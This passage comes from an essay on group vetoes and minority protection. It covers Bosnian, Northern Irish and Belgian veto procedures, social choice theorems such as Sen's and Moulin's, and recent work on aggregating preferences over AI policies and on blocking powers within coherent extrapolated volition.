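3. If a majority of another people's delegates does object, the speaker convenes a joint commission of three members, one from each people.
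4. If the commission can't settle the matter within five days, the case goes to the Constitutional Court, which treats it as urgent.

If the Court accepts the claim, the proposal again needs a majority within each group, so the delegates who complained can vote it down. If the Court rejects the claim, the proposal continues under the ordinary rules.

The Constitutional Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina's *Decision on Admissibility and Merits* (2017) shows the whole sequence. On 4 May 2017 the upper house took up a bill to change the election law, and all five Bosniak delegates declared it destructive. The five Croat delegates and three of the Serbs disagreed, and the other two Serbs abstained. The commission met the same day and failed to agree. The speaker referred the case on 8 May, and the Court rejected the claim on 6 July, after it had held up the bill for nine weeks.

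Under the constitution, the Court need only review such cases for "procedural regularity", but it interprets this broadly. According to Kulenović, it checks whether the delegates followed the procedure, then whether the proposal concerns a vital interest, and finally whether it violates that interest.

### How the Court defines a vital interest

The Court has always refused to list vital interests. It treats vital interest as a functional idea, tied to the position of the three peoples in a democratic state. It regards effective participation in political decisions as the central case, because such participation prevents one people from dominating another. It also holds that protecting a people's interests must not endanger the working of the state. Kulenović identifies several more specific interests in the decisions up to about 2013, including the use of a people's language in education,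 its traditions and religious life, and the return of refugees.

The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, criticised this arrangement in 2005. According to the Constitutional Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina's own history (2025), the Commission thought it inappropriate to leave such a political task to judges without guidance in the constitution's text.

In June 2004 the Court upheld a claim by Croat delegates against a draft law on higher education that would have allowed universities to use only one or two of the country's three official languages. It found the draft destructive of the Croats' vital interest because it did not provide for equal use of all three. A month earlier it had upheld a Bosniak claim against changes to the law on refugees, which concerned property and people's chance to return to homes lost through ethnic cleansing.

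The Bosniak delegates argued that the election bill left in place discrimination that the European Court of Human Rights had condemned. They lost in 2017, partly because the Constitutional Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina found that ending this discrimination was in the interest of everyone in the country, so the Bosniaks could not claim it as their own vital interest.

They also objected because the bill would have stopped three of the ten cantons in the Federation, the mainly Bosniak and Croat entity, from electing Bosniak members to the Federation's upper house. The census had counted more than 8,000 Bosniaks in two of those cantons. The Court replied that the bill applied the same formula to all three peoples and left each of them without seats in some cantons, so Bosniaks were no worse off than the others. The Court's president, Mirsad Ćeman, dissented.

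Kulenović thinks the final stage of the test amounts to a ban on collective discrimination. This makes the test easier for judges to apply, but it changes what the veto protects. Suppose P is a law to drain every lake, and only newcomers live on lakes. The law's terms treat everybody alike, so a judge who compared only those would let it through. Considering the law's effects would reveal the difference, but the judge would have to predict them. Newcomers threatened by P need a test of how severely it would harm them. A test of equal treatment would help them only if the judge applied it to the law's effects.

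The Constitutional Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina lists twelve decisions in its digest of vital-interest cases from 2004 to 2017. It upheld the two claims from 2004, rejected eight and held that the other two concerned matters it could not review. Bosniak delegates brought ten of the twelve cases and Croat delegates brought two. Dnevnik.ba's *Christian Schmidt*, an article hostile to the main Bosniak party, counts fourteen Bosniak vetoes up to April 2022 and still two by Croats. Bosniaks, the main users of this minority veto, are the largest of the three peoples and so not a minority in the usual sense.

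Bosnia also has entity voting, which lets representatives of either entity block state legislation without proving that a vital interest is at stake. Serbs dominate Republika Srpska, one of the two entities, so Serb delegates had less need of the vital-interest veto. Kulenović reports that entity voting often blocks legislation. A low count of vital-interest vetoes is therefore weak evidence of restraint.

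In late 2025 the Serb delegates brought a claim over proposals to replace one parliamentarian, Snježana Novaković-Bursać, with another, Nenad Vuković, on delegations to European and other foreign bodies. Vuković belonged to the Serb caucus. According to the Court's *166th Plenary Session* (2026), the judges rejected the claim in January 2026 because the delegates had not explained how appointing a Serb would reduce Serb representation.

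### The lower-level vetoes

Each of Bosnia's two entities has a similar veto, with a written list of vital interests that includes education, religion, language, culture, public information and territorial organisation. The list ends with any other matter that two-thirds of one people's caucus considers vital, so the text sets no limit on the veto's subject matter, and judges set one instead.

In Republika Srpska, judges have done much to limit the vital-interest veto. Istinomjer's *Odluke Vijeća za zaštitu vitalnog nacionalnog interesa Ustavnog suda RS* (2025) lists nine rulings between 2007 and May 2025 in which the Constitutional Court's vital-interest council found a violation. N1's *RS Constitutional Court rules no violation of Bosniak vital national interest* (2025) reports that the council had reached its 173rd session by October 2025. These figures don't give a success rate, because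 a session is not the same as a claim, but successful claims are clearly uncommon.

Some of the nine rulings concerned symbols, such as the entity's anthem and public holidays, but others went further. In 2021 the council examined a law on the Serbian language and the Cyrillic script clause by clause and found that only two provisions harmed Croats and Bosniaks. In May 2025 it ruled against a law on protecting the entity's constitutional order. In August 2026 it objected to a reference to the "feelings of the Serb people" in a law on cemeteries and rejected a claim about the criminal code (Grujić 2026, *RS Constitutional Court upholds Bosniak challenge to Cemetery Law*).

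The council often dismisses claims without considering their substance. It will not normally review resolutions or declarations, because it considers them political statements with no legal force. Kulenović disagrees, because such declarations helped break up Bosnia's constitutional order in the early 1990s and can still discourage refugees from returning. The council followed the same approach in May 2026, when it dismissed Bosniak and Croat complaints about a resolution on the Croatian fascist state of the Second World War, according to FENA's *RS Vital Interest Council rules it cannot review NDH-related decisions* (2026). In July it did the same with a Bosniak complaint about a declaration on protecting the Serb people's vital interests.

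The council also dismisses claims that give no reasons. In a 2008 case, two peoples' caucuses objected to the same bill on essentially the same grounds. The council upheld one claim and dismissed the other because the delegates who brought it had not explained it. A veto can therefore fail because its holders are careless, which adds to the problem of lazy guardians for those, such as animals, who need somebody else to invoke it.

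A deeper difficulty is that the council may disregard a decision's likely consequences, as it did when it ruled on a referendum in October 2025. Bosniak delegates feared what would follow if the entity carried out the result. SRNA's *No violation of Bosniak vital national interest regarding referendum* (2025), from Republika Srpska's own news agency, reports that the council found concerns and assumptions about possible consequences legally irrelevant, and said that the decision to hold a referendum applied equally to all citizens. There are good reasons to keep judges from speculating, but almost every policy like P is harmful because of its consequences, and a veto is of little use if the council can't consider them until they happen.

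In the Federation, Croats have used the veto most. *Don't believe the Hype*, an analysis by the think tank European Stability Initiative, reports 14 uses between 1994 and 2013, 11 of them by Croats. Only six disputes had reached the entity's court. The secretary of the Federation's upper house said the veto was used rationally and rarely.

### Northern Ireland's petition of concern

In Northern Ireland, no judge decides whether a veto protects a vital interest. Under the law that implemented the 1998 peace agreement, any 30 members of the Assembly could sign a petition of concern, and the measure then needed cross-community support. That meant either a majority overall and within both the unionist and nationalist groups, or 60% overall with at least 40% of each group. The agreement envisaged a special committee that could examine whether a measure met equality requirements, but in practice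 members did not have to show that a petition concerned a vital interest.

Members presented seven petitions in the Assembly's first term, from 1998 to 2003, and 33 in the term from 2007 to 2011. In the next term, which ended in 2016, they presented about 115. They sometimes lodged separate petitions against several amendments to the same bill, so the figures overstate the number of disputes, but the increase was still large. Most of it came from the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), which had won 38 of the 108 seats in 2011 and could supply the 30 signatures needed on its own.

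The petitions often had little to do with relations between unionists and nationalists. The DUP used them to shield its ministers from censure, and nationalist parties used one in 2015 to stop a bill on welfare reform. In November 2015 a motion in favour of same-sex marriage won a majority, with 53 votes, after four earlier motions had failed to win one, but a DUP petition defeated it. The motion would not have changed the law by itself. The British parliament legislated for same-sex marriage in Northern Ireland in 2019.

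A DUP member might have replied that marriage is a religious matter and that religion appears on most lists of vital interests. This would have been a fair point if the veto were limited by subject, but a weak one under a test of severe harm, since the change would not have forced unionists into any marriage. It would also have failed the Bosnian Court's test, because the change treated unionists and nationalists alike. The case resembles Calhoun's in that a protected group used its veto to preserve a status quo that disadvantaged people whom the rules did not recognise as a group.

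The British parliament changed the rules in 2022, following an agreement among the Northern Irish parties two years earlier. A petition now needs signatures from at least two parties. It delays the vote by 14 days, after which 30 members must confirm that they still want the vote to require cross-community support. Members can no longer use petitions against action over a member's conduct, or at a bill's second stage, when the Assembly debates the bill's general principles.

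The two-party rule may matter less than it appears. The Assembly shrank to 90 seats in 2017, and no party won 30 of them in that year's election or in May 2022, so none could have reached 30 signatures alone. The reform still lets the signatories judge whether their own petition is justified. It makes a petition slower and harder to use but does not limit it to vital interests.

### Belgium's alarm bell

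Belgium's alarm-bell procedure is a veto that only delays a bill. Since 1970 the members of each chamber of the federal parliament have belonged to a Dutch or a French language group. If three-quarters of a group sign a motion declaring that a bill could gravely damage relations between the communities, the chamber suspends work on it. The cabinet, which has equal numbers of Dutch- and French-speaking ministers, not counting the prime minister, has 30 days to give a reasoned opinion and may suggest amendments. The chamber then votes. A language group can use the procedure only once on the same bill and can't use it on budgets.

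French-speaking members have used the procedure twice, in 1985 over a bill about higher education in Limburg and in 2010 over splitting the electoral district around Brussels. Both times it delayed the legislation but gave nobody a final veto.

Judging by Belgium's record, a power to delay seems better than a power to block. A group that can delay a law by only 30 days has little reason to hold out for unrelated concessions. In the running example, the newcomers' threat to refuse Q would be empty if the incumbents could pass Q a month later. But the newcomers also could not stop P. They could only delay it and hope that the incumbents' concern weight rose above 0.18 in the meantime.

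The alarm bell procedure has also been used rarely because French speakers had stronger protections. The most sensitive Belgian laws already need a majority in each language group as well as two-thirds of the votes overall, and the cabinet, which is divided equally between the language groups, filters out many provocative bills before parliament sees them. A group that had only the alarm bell procedure would be much less secure.

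### Whether anyone can police the limit

The Bosnian cases show that a court can repeatedly rule that a group's interest is not vital without the group walking out of parliament for good. The state court rejected ten of the twelve claims in its digest, including claims about an electricity transmission company and the dismissal of ministers. Northern Ireland had no arbiter, and petitions there covered almost anything. The two places differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the contrast is what one would expect if arbiters matter.

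Even when a court rejects a claim, the legislation has already been delayed. In 2013 Bosnia had no valid law on personal identification numbers, so parents couldn't get them for newborn children, and large protests broke out in Sarajevo. Bosniak delegates then blocked a replacement law, arguing that adopting it by urgent procedure threatened their people's vital interest, as BiH Dayton Project reported. In September the Court held that it could not review a decision to use an urgent procedure. A group that wants a concession can exploit such a delay even when it expects to lose in court, especially as an unsuccessful claim carries no penalty. Belgium limits the problem modestly by letting a group use the alarm-bell procedure only once per bill.

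Limits by subject look easiest to police, but they are easy to get wrong. Kulenović compared the lists in force in Bosnia, Kosovo and North Macedonia and found that culture, religion, language, symbols and education appear on nearly all of them. These subjects are sensible choices for peoples who fear assimilation, but they would not help the newcomers if P concerned drainage. Defining the limit by who is affected works no better. The American philosopher Iris Marion Young proposed in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990) that oppressed groups should have a veto over policies that directly affect them, such as reproductive rights for women. Brian Barry, a British political theorist, replied that hardly any policy affects only one group. Q also affects the newcomers directly, so Young's rule would give them the general veto and let them hold out for R. Severity is a better criterion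 here, but it gives the arbiter the most discretion.

Much therefore depends on the arbiter, and Bosnia shows how vulnerable an arbiter can be. Its Constitutional Court should have nine judges. The Federation's lower house chooses four and Republika Srpska's assembly chooses two. The president of the European Court of Human Rights chooses the other three, who must come from outside Bosnia and its neighbours and are meant to break ethnic ties. Seada Palavrić, writing as the Court's president in a history of the Court, says that in her 19 years there the national judges had never been unanimous in any key ruling on whether a law was constitutional.

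Republika Srpska objects to the foreign judges and to some of the Court's rulings, and since 2022 its assembly has refused to fill its seats on the Court. According to the Court's *Annual Report* for 2025, the Court has had seven judges since 2024, and its backlog grew from 2,964 cases at the end of 2021 to 13,653 at the end of 2025. Any decision needs five votes, so the loss of three more judges would stop the Court altogether. To avoid losing another, it changed its rules so that judges who reach 70 can stay until a successor arrives. The Court still decides vital-interest disputes fairly quickly, and the one about Vuković took about two months. But a single group has come close to disabling the body that decides when all the groups may use their vetoes. An arbiter therefore does not securely protect newcomers if the incumbents appoint its members or can decline to appoint them.

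### People outside the named groups

A group veto requires somebody to decide which groups get one. Bosnia's constitution refers to everyone who is not a Bosniak, Croat or Serb as "Others". They include members of national minorities and people who decline to state an ethnicity, perhaps because their parents came from different groups. Others have no delegates in the state's House of Peoples, so they have no veto there.

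Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not stand for Bosnia's House of Peoples or for the country's three-member presidency. In *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that both exclusions were discriminatory. It reached the same conclusion about the presidency in 2014 for Azra Zornić, who describes herself simply as a citizen of Bosnia, and in 2016 for Ilijaz Pilav. Pilav is a Bosniak and so belongs to a protected people, but he could not stand for the presidency because he lives in Republika Srpska, where only a Serb may be elected to it.

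More than fifteen years after the first judgment, the rules were still in force. An amendment must pass the House of Peoples, whose members hold the vetoes and owe their seats to the existing categories. Avaz's *Komšić urges Constitutional Court that provisions on vital interest be declared unconstitutional* reports that Željko Komšić, a member of the presidency, tried to get around parliament by asking the Constitutional Court to strike down the entities' veto rules. He argued that they let only the constituent peoples declare anything they like a vital interest.

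Critics also say that such vetoes harden the divisions they are meant to manage, since politicians get more power by speaking for one group than by appealing to several. In Northern Ireland, members who designate themselves "Other" count towards the overall total in a cross-community vote but not towards either group's total. In 2001 several temporarily redesignated themselves as unionists so that the Assembly could elect a first minister.

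Defenders of Bosnia's arrangements argue that peoples who had just fought one another would hardly have accepted majority rule. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in 2009 that the arrangements had helped to end a brutal war and that peace had required the three peoples' consent. It let Bosnia keep power-sharing as long as it stopped excluding some people from it entirely. This is a strong defence of the 1995 settlement, but a weaker reason to keep the same list of groups indefinitely.

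Another argument for excluding "Others", made by the constitutional scholar Goran Marković, is that they are too varied to have vital interests in common. Kulenović replies that the same reasoning would disqualify the Bosniaks, whose delegates had been divided in all six of their most recent uses of the veto when he wrote. He sees a more practical obstacle in the courts' test, which is whether a law treats one people worse than the other two, because it is unclear with whom the courts should compare "Others". Newcomers who differ from the incumbents in most of their needs would raise the same problem, which is one more reason to prefer a test of severe harm.

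Lijphart's own answer is to let groups define themselves. Any group that won enough seats could have a veto without being named in the constitution. Northern Ireland's petition comes close to this, since any 30 members may sign it, whatever their designation. But a small group may never reach the threshold. Thirty signatures are a third of the present Assembly, and the ten newcomers are a tenth of their community. Even if each of them held a seat, they would need more than twenty sympathetic incumbents to reach a one-third threshold and object to P.

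## What social choice theory proves about vetoes

A threshold of thirty signatures measures how many people sign, not what they stand to lose. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining individual preferences into one decision, shows when a veto must depend on numbers in this way and when it doesn't have to. It also shows that protections for two groups can conflict with each other or with something everybody wants.

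### Sen's theorem

The economist Amartya Sen proved the best-known result about such conflicts in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). He considered rules that take each person's ranking of the options and produce a social ranking, which must always be good enough to identify a best option. He then imposed three conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works whatever rankings people have.
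- **The weak Pareto principle.** If everybody prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- **Minimal liberalism.** At least two people each control at least one pair of options, meaning that society ranks the pair as that person does.

No rule satisfies all three. People often complain that majority rule is illiberal, and Sen's theorem extends the complaint to unanimous preferences.

Suppose the incumbents live beside a lake and the newcomers live on it. The incumbents decide whether to light the shore at night, and the newcomers decide whether to sing. Members of each group share the same preferences, so each group can be treated as one person. The incumbents would like the lights on but care more about quiet. The newcomers would like to sing but care more about darkness.

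| | Incumbents | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Lit, quiet | Dark, singing |
| Second | Dark, quiet | Dark, quiet |
| Third | Lit, singing | Lit, singing |
| Worst | Dark, singing | Lit, quiet |

1. If there is singing anyway, the incumbents prefer light. They control the lighting, so "lit, singing" beats "dark, singing".
2. If the shore is dark anyway, the newcomers prefer to sing. They control the singing, so "dark, singing" beats "dark, quiet".
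3. Both groups prefer "dark, quiet" to "lit, singing", so by the Pareto principle it ranks higher.

This is a cycle. The fourth option, "lit, quiet", loses to "lit, singing" because the newcomers control the singing. Every option loses to another, so none is best.

The general proof works the same way. Suppose person 1 has the right to decide between x and y, and person 2 between z and w. Let person 1 rank the options w, x, y, z and person 2 rank them y, z, w, x, while everybody else prefers w to x and y to z. Then x beats y by person 1's right, y beats z unanimously, z beats w by person 2's right, and w beats x unanimously. If the two pairs share an option, the cycle has three options instead of four.

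Sen's impossibility result holds even if each person's control runs in only one direction, according to a set of Amsterdam lecture slides that borrow his title, *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009). This matters because protections usually run in one direction. Newcomers may be able to insist on keeping the lake but not on draining it.

A weaker kind of veto avoids the cycle by stopping society from ranking y above x without making it rank x above y. If everybody has this veto over every pair, society ranks one option above another only when all agree, which leaves most options undefeated. Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, consider rules that never cycle, respect unanimous preferences and rank each pair of options using only people's preferences over that pair. They show that when options outnumber people, any such rule gives somebody this weaker veto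 over at least a certain number of pairs. The result doesn't determine who that is, so it doesn't guarantee a veto to the person with most to lose.

### Gibbard's extension and three escapes

The American philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1974 that rights can conflict even without the Pareto principle, if everyone fully controls their own affairs. Suppose the incumbents choose which end of the lake to fish from and the newcomers choose which end to rest at. The incumbents want both groups at the same end, and the newcomers want them at opposite ends. Whichever of the four possible arrangements is proposed, one group would use its control to change it, so the two groups' rights together rule out all four.

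Gibbard's remedy was to let people waive their rights. Karni, in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, calls these alienable rights and notes that they are consistent with the Pareto principle. Roughly, a right lapses if exercising it would lead others to exercise theirs and leave its holder no better off than before. If the newcomers insisted on singing, starting from "dark, quiet", the incumbents would turn on the lights, and the newcomers prefer "dark, quiet" to "lit, singing". So they waive the right to sing. The incumbents waive the right to light the shore for the same reason, and "dark, quiet" remains the outcome. But once the shore is dark, the newcomers would still gain by singing, so somebody has to enforce the bargain.

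Another escape is to ignore preferences about other people's affairs. Both groups prefer "dark, quiet" to "lit, singing" only because each dislikes what the other does. If those dislikes don't count, the Pareto principle no longer favors "dark, quiet", and the outcome is "lit, singing". This is consistent, although both groups would still prefer "dark, quiet". The researcher Thomas Cederborg's rule for CEV is related, since it gives each person influence over which preferences about that person count.

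Rights can also be treated as permitted moves in a game. A right to sing then means that the newcomers may sing or not as they choose, and it implies no social ranking of outcomes. Each group does what it likes best given the other's behaviour, which again leads to "lit, singing". In Gibbard's chase around the lake, the groups may never settle, but there is no contradiction because nobody has to declare one arrangement best. The drawback is that a right guarantees only that a group may act in a certain way, not that it will get a particular result.

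### Interests in what other people do

In the running example, the newcomers' vital interest depends on what the incumbents do. If P drains the lake, nothing the newcomers do in their own sphere will save them. A hen's interest in not living in a cage likewise depends on what people do.

Ignoring preferences about other people's affairs would then remove the preference that needs protection, unless the rules already treat the lake as the newcomers' affair. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, the philosopher Christian List similarly argues that a version of Sen's paradox arises for the view that freedom requires protection from other people's power to interfere. He argues that this view cannot easily escape the paradox by restricting the preferences people may have.

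The game version remains an option only if its rules forbid the incumbents from draining, because giving the newcomers more moves would not stop a pump. That ban is in effect an entrenched right, expressed as a rule of the game.

Groups that can bargain can still trade rights, and the result depends on who holds the right at the start. If the newcomers hold it, the incumbents can't offer enough to buy it. If the incumbents hold the right to drain the lake, the newcomers must offer them something worth at least the 90 units the incumbents would give up by choosing Q over P. Artificial minds might have work to offer. Animals can't make an offer, and a guardian who could waive their rights might do so for too little in return.

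The philosopher Hun Chung has proved that Sen's conflict can return even when people conceive of the same events differently, Mapping Ignorance reports. Letting each side describe the situation in its own terms therefore does not guarantee that they avoid the conflict, even when newcomers are very unlike the incumbents.

A limit on severe harm avoids the conflict. Suppose the rules exclude any policy that leaves somebody more than 10 units below the status quo. If everybody prefers policy x to a permitted policy y, then x leaves each person better off than y does, so x is also permitted. The rules therefore never exclude a policy that everybody prefers to a permitted one, however many groups have the protection and whoever causes the harm. Vetoes over listed subjects such as lighting and singing can exclude such a policy, which is another reason to define vital interests by severity.

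### The cost of requiring more agreement

Requiring a larger majority can protect minorities without naming them or their interests. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analyse the choice of voting rule in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagine a person who is choosing a rule and expects to win some future votes and lose others.

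This person faces two kinds of cost. The first is external costs, the losses that other people's decisions impose on them. These are highest if any member can act for the whole group. In Buchanan and Tullock's example, anybody can order repairs to their own street at the taxpayers' expense, so the town spends too much on roads. External costs fall as more people must agree, and they reach zero at unanimity, because the person can then refuse any harmful proposal.

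Decision-making costs, by contrast, rise as more members must agree. The rise is slow at first because the others can replace a member who asks for too much. Near unanimity, they have no replacement, so each member can try to claim the whole gain from agreement, as holdouts do in real legislatures. Buchanan and Tullock think that bargaining costs might approach infinity in a large group under unanimity. The best rule minimizes the sum of external and decision-making costs.

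Some invented cost curves show how higher stakes raise the required majority. Let q be the share of the group that must agree, k the stakes, k(1 − q) the external cost, and 4/(1 − q) the decision-making cost. The total cost is lowest when 1 − q = 2/√k, so the best rule requires 80% to agree when k = 100 and 90% when the stakes are four times as high. Buchanan and Tullock likewise recommend something close to unanimity for decisions that could take away established human or property rights. They mention zoning boards, which may need near-consensus among the neighbours before changing the permitted use of a plot.

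This reasoning suits people who don't know which side they will be on, but the newcomers already know. Ninety people favour P, so a rule that protects the newcomers would have to require at least 91 votes out of 100. Any ten people could then block anything, including ten incumbents with a trivial complaint. With a single newcomer, only unanimity would be enough. If the newcomers have no votes, even unanimity doesn't protect them, because all 90 incumbents agree on P and the whole external cost falls on people whose consent the rule doesn't require.

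Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014), in *Get Rid of Unanimity*, argue that majority rule with a separate veto is better than unanimity. Under unanimity, a "no" vote is automatically a veto, so nobody can express a mild doubt without blocking the proposal. A separate veto removes that problem, but each holder can still use it for any purpose.

### The proportional veto principle

How much blocking power can a rule give to every group without the groups ever blocking everything? The French economist Hervé Moulin answered this in *The proportional veto principle* (1981). Roughly, a group can block a share of the options equal to its share of the voters. More exactly, t of n voters facing m options can block

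v(t) = ⌈mt/n⌉ − 1

of them, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. Ianovski and Kondratev (2021), in *Computing the Proportional Veto Core*, explain why the formula has this form. All n voters together can block m − 1 options, which leaves one. And if there is one more option than there are voters, each voter can block one.

A group blocks an option c if its members all prefer every option in some set B to c, and they have enough vetoes to strike out everything outside B. The options that no group blocks make up the proportional veto core. Moulin proved that this core always contains at least one option. If a rule gives groups more veto power than the formula does, while treating groups of equal size alike, its core will sometimes be empty.

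Ianovski and Kondratev give an example in which 60 people rank three options a, b, c and 40 people rank them b, c, a. Majority rule picks a, the last choice of the 40. Under Moulin's rule, each group can block one option. The 40 block a, the 60 block c, and b is left. Whether b is a better result than a depends on what is being decided. If the options are meeting times, most people can probably attend at b. But if they are candidates for president, b might get little done in office because 60% of voters preferred a.

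In the running example, m = 4 and n = 100. The newcomers can block ⌈0.4⌉ − 1 = 0 policies, and the incumbents can block ⌈3.6⌉ − 1 = 3. The incumbents strike out Q, R and S, leaving only P. Moulin's principle, which he designed to protect minorities, therefore gives the newcomers the same −50 as majority rule. The result would be the same if P gave each newcomer −5,000, because the rule uses only rankings.

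The newcomers can't have more under a rule that treats all voters and all options alike, because if any ten people could block any one policy, four separate groups of ten could each block a different one and leave none. Four groups of 25 could do the same, so a group needs at least 26 members to block one policy out of four.

A longer list of options helps the newcomers. With 11 policies, they can block ⌈1.1⌉ − 1 = 1, so they strike out P. The incumbents can block nine of the other ten, leaving their favourite, which is Q unless they prefer one of the seven additions. But if all seven additions are other ways to drain the lake, the newcomers can stop only one of eight ruinous policies. To strike out all eight, they would need a list of 81 policies, with the other 73 harmless.

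When policies vary continuously, as water levels do, the rounding disappears. Ten newcomers among a hundred people can rule out about a tenth of all possible policies, and one newcomer can rule out about a hundredth. Whether that is enough to protect them depends on what share of the possible policies would be ruinous, which in turn depends on how someone has defined the set of possible policies.

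### Combining preferences over AI policies

An AI that acts repeatedly on behalf of many people chooses from a continuous space of this kind. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) studies an AI that observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and moves to a new state with some probability. A policy specifies how likely the AI is to take each action in each state. Each person assigns their own rewards to states and actions. Adding up these rewards would require a common unit, so the paper uses rankings instead.

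A policy can be described by how often it leads the AI to take each action in each state. The possible sets of frequencies form a many-sided solid, and shares of its volume replace counts of options. A group S among n people blocks a policy if all its members prefer every policy in some region to it, and that region fills at least 1 − |S|/n + ε of the volume, where ε is a small margin. To find a policy that no group can block, the algorithm lets each person in turn remove the remaining policies they like least, up to roughly 1/n of the original volume. It then picks the policy with the highest total reward among those left. In a population of 100, ten newcomers with identical preferences would each remove about another hundredth of the volume, or about a tenth in all.

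*Policy Aggregation* also contains a guarantee that doesn't weaken when a group is small. However many people there are, some policy is at least as good for each person as about 37% of all policies by volume. The algorithm looks for a policy that makes the lowest percentage for any person as high as possible. In the running example, both groups rank Q second out of four, while one ranks P first and the other ranks it last. A rule based on the least favourable ranking therefore chooses Q, even if there is only one newcomer.

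Alamdari and colleagues tested this rule, though not the veto core, on a simulated inspector who could visit only one of five warehouses at a time. With five people who each cared about a different warehouse, the Gini index of inequality was 0.02 under the rule, compared with 0.44 when the AI maximised total reward. However, the guarantee is still about the share of policies that the chosen policy beats, not how much harm it does. If half of all policies would ruin the newcomers, a policy better than 37% of them might be ruinous too. The proof that a suitable policy exists also relies on mixing policies, which may not help if draining the lake occasionally is as bad as draining it for good.

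*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) applies the proportional veto to statements that a language model writes to express a group's shared opinion. The number of possible statements is practically infinite, so the paper measures a set of statements by how likely the model is to produce one of them. If the model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and an insult to a minority 1% of the time, a small minority can block the insult. Under the Schulze rule, a majoritarian method that one well-known system for writing such statements uses, the insult wins if a slight majority prefers it and everyone regards the neutral summaries as interchangeable.

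The minority's power therefore depends on how the options are weighted, and some weightings remove it. Chooi and colleagues consider weighting each option by people's total utility for it. In the running example, suppose each person's utilities add up to 1 and their worst policy has utility 0. P then carries about 56% of the weight, so only a group of more than 56% of the community could block it.

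They also simulated voters with a language model and measured what share of each objecting group one would have to ignore before no group could block the chosen statement (lower is better). A method based on the veto core scored almost zero on all six topics. Models that wrote their own common-ground statements did fairly well for a mixed population but much worse for a conservative one. On abortion, a model given no information about the conservative voters scored 0.28, worse than a statement picked at random. An AI's general estimate of what is acceptable seems to be a poor substitute for asking the people concerned.

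Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, ask which options a society should permit at all, for instance when setting limits on what an AI may do. Under one of their rules, a group can block only options that all its members disapprove of, and its power depends on how many people approve of the option. A group of s among n people can always block a share s/(n − s) of the options. For the newcomers this is 10/90, or about 11%, so they could block one policy once the list has ten policies instead of eleven.

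Their other idea helps the newcomers more. If everyone approves of some option, society should rule out any option that someone disapproves of. Suppose people approve of whatever is better for them than the status quo. Then everyone approves of Q and R, but the newcomers disapprove of P, so P is ruled out even though the newcomers have no veto. However, ten incumbents could make P eligible again by claiming that it is the only acceptable policy, and eleven could make it the only eligible option. Dong and colleagues assume that voters are truthful, but people who would gain from P have a reason to lie.

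Most of the other recent work protects groups in proportion to their size. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) extends Moulin's idea to voters who only mark options as acceptable or not. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) describes rules with an adjustable balance between majority power and minority protection, and lists wind-farm siting and spent nuclear fuel among the veto core's practical uses. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) aims for a tenth of the voters to agree with at least a tenth of an AI's pairwise rankings, though that tenth might not include the one comparison on which their lives depend.

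### Numbers and intensity

Storable votes let a small group trade influence on minor matters for influence on major ones. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008) studies a system that gives everybody a stock of votes to cast as they like over a series of decisions. If there are ten decisions and ten votes each, the ten newcomers can cast all 100 of their votes against P and defeat 90 incumbents who cast one each. They would then have no votes left for the other nine decisions, and they would lose if the incumbents also saved their votes for P. The system therefore protects an intense minority against a fairly indifferent majority. A lone newcomer would need at least 91 decisions to save enough votes to defeat the same 90 incumbents.

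| Rule | Ten newcomers and P | One newcomer and P |
|---|---|---|
| 91% majority, with newcomers voting | They can block it | Cannot block it |
| Proportional veto, four policies | They cannot block it | Cannot block it |
| Proportional veto, continuous policies | Safe if ruinous policies fill less than about 10% of the space | Safe if they fill less than about 1% |
| Best worst-case ranking | Q wins | Q wins |
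| Veto over severe harm | They can block it | Can block it |

A veto over severe harm can protect a single newcomer and still leave society at least one option. The status quo counts as harmless by definition, however bad it is, so it remains available even if everyone uses their veto at once. The veto also requires a measure of harm, because a ranking of options is the same whether the last one means a loss of one unit or fifty. Newcomers have an incentive to exaggerate their losses, and incumbents have an incentive to understate those losses.

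## Vetoes inside coherent extrapolated volition

An AI that carried out CEV would work out for itself how badly a policy would hurt each person, so people would gain little by exaggerating. A veto based on severe harm therefore looks more practical under CEV than in a human parliament. Yudkowsky and his critics have suggested several blocking powers for CEV, though most were designed to protect humans from other humans.

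### Easier to block than to act

In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote that it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it. Strong disagreement takes away the AI's reason to act. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent a specific outcome than to bring one about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake hugely, for reasons nobody today can follow. The AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

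This amounts to a weak veto that nobody in particular holds, and its force depends on how many people object and how strongly. Under an invented formula, for example, the AI adopts a policy only if the gains of those who favour it exceed k times the losses of those who oppose it. With ten newcomers, the incumbents gain 180 units from P and the newcomers lose 500, so the AI rejects it even at k = 1. With a single newcomer, the loss is only 50, and the AI rejects P only if k is at least 3.6. A large k protects very small groups, but it also lets a few people with strong feelings block policies that nearly everyone wants.

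The formula helps newcomers only if they belong to the extrapolation base, since otherwise their losses don't enter it.

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a different problem, which affects people inside the base too. Suppose humanity's wishes don't cohere on whether to protect, persecute or ignore an unpopular minority. If the AI then does nothing, the majority is free to attack the minority by its own means. The newcomers' objections might stop the AI from draining the lake, for example, but the incumbents could still buy pumps. The AI could confiscate the pumps only if people's wishes cohered on doing so, and 90 people who want the water would oppose it.

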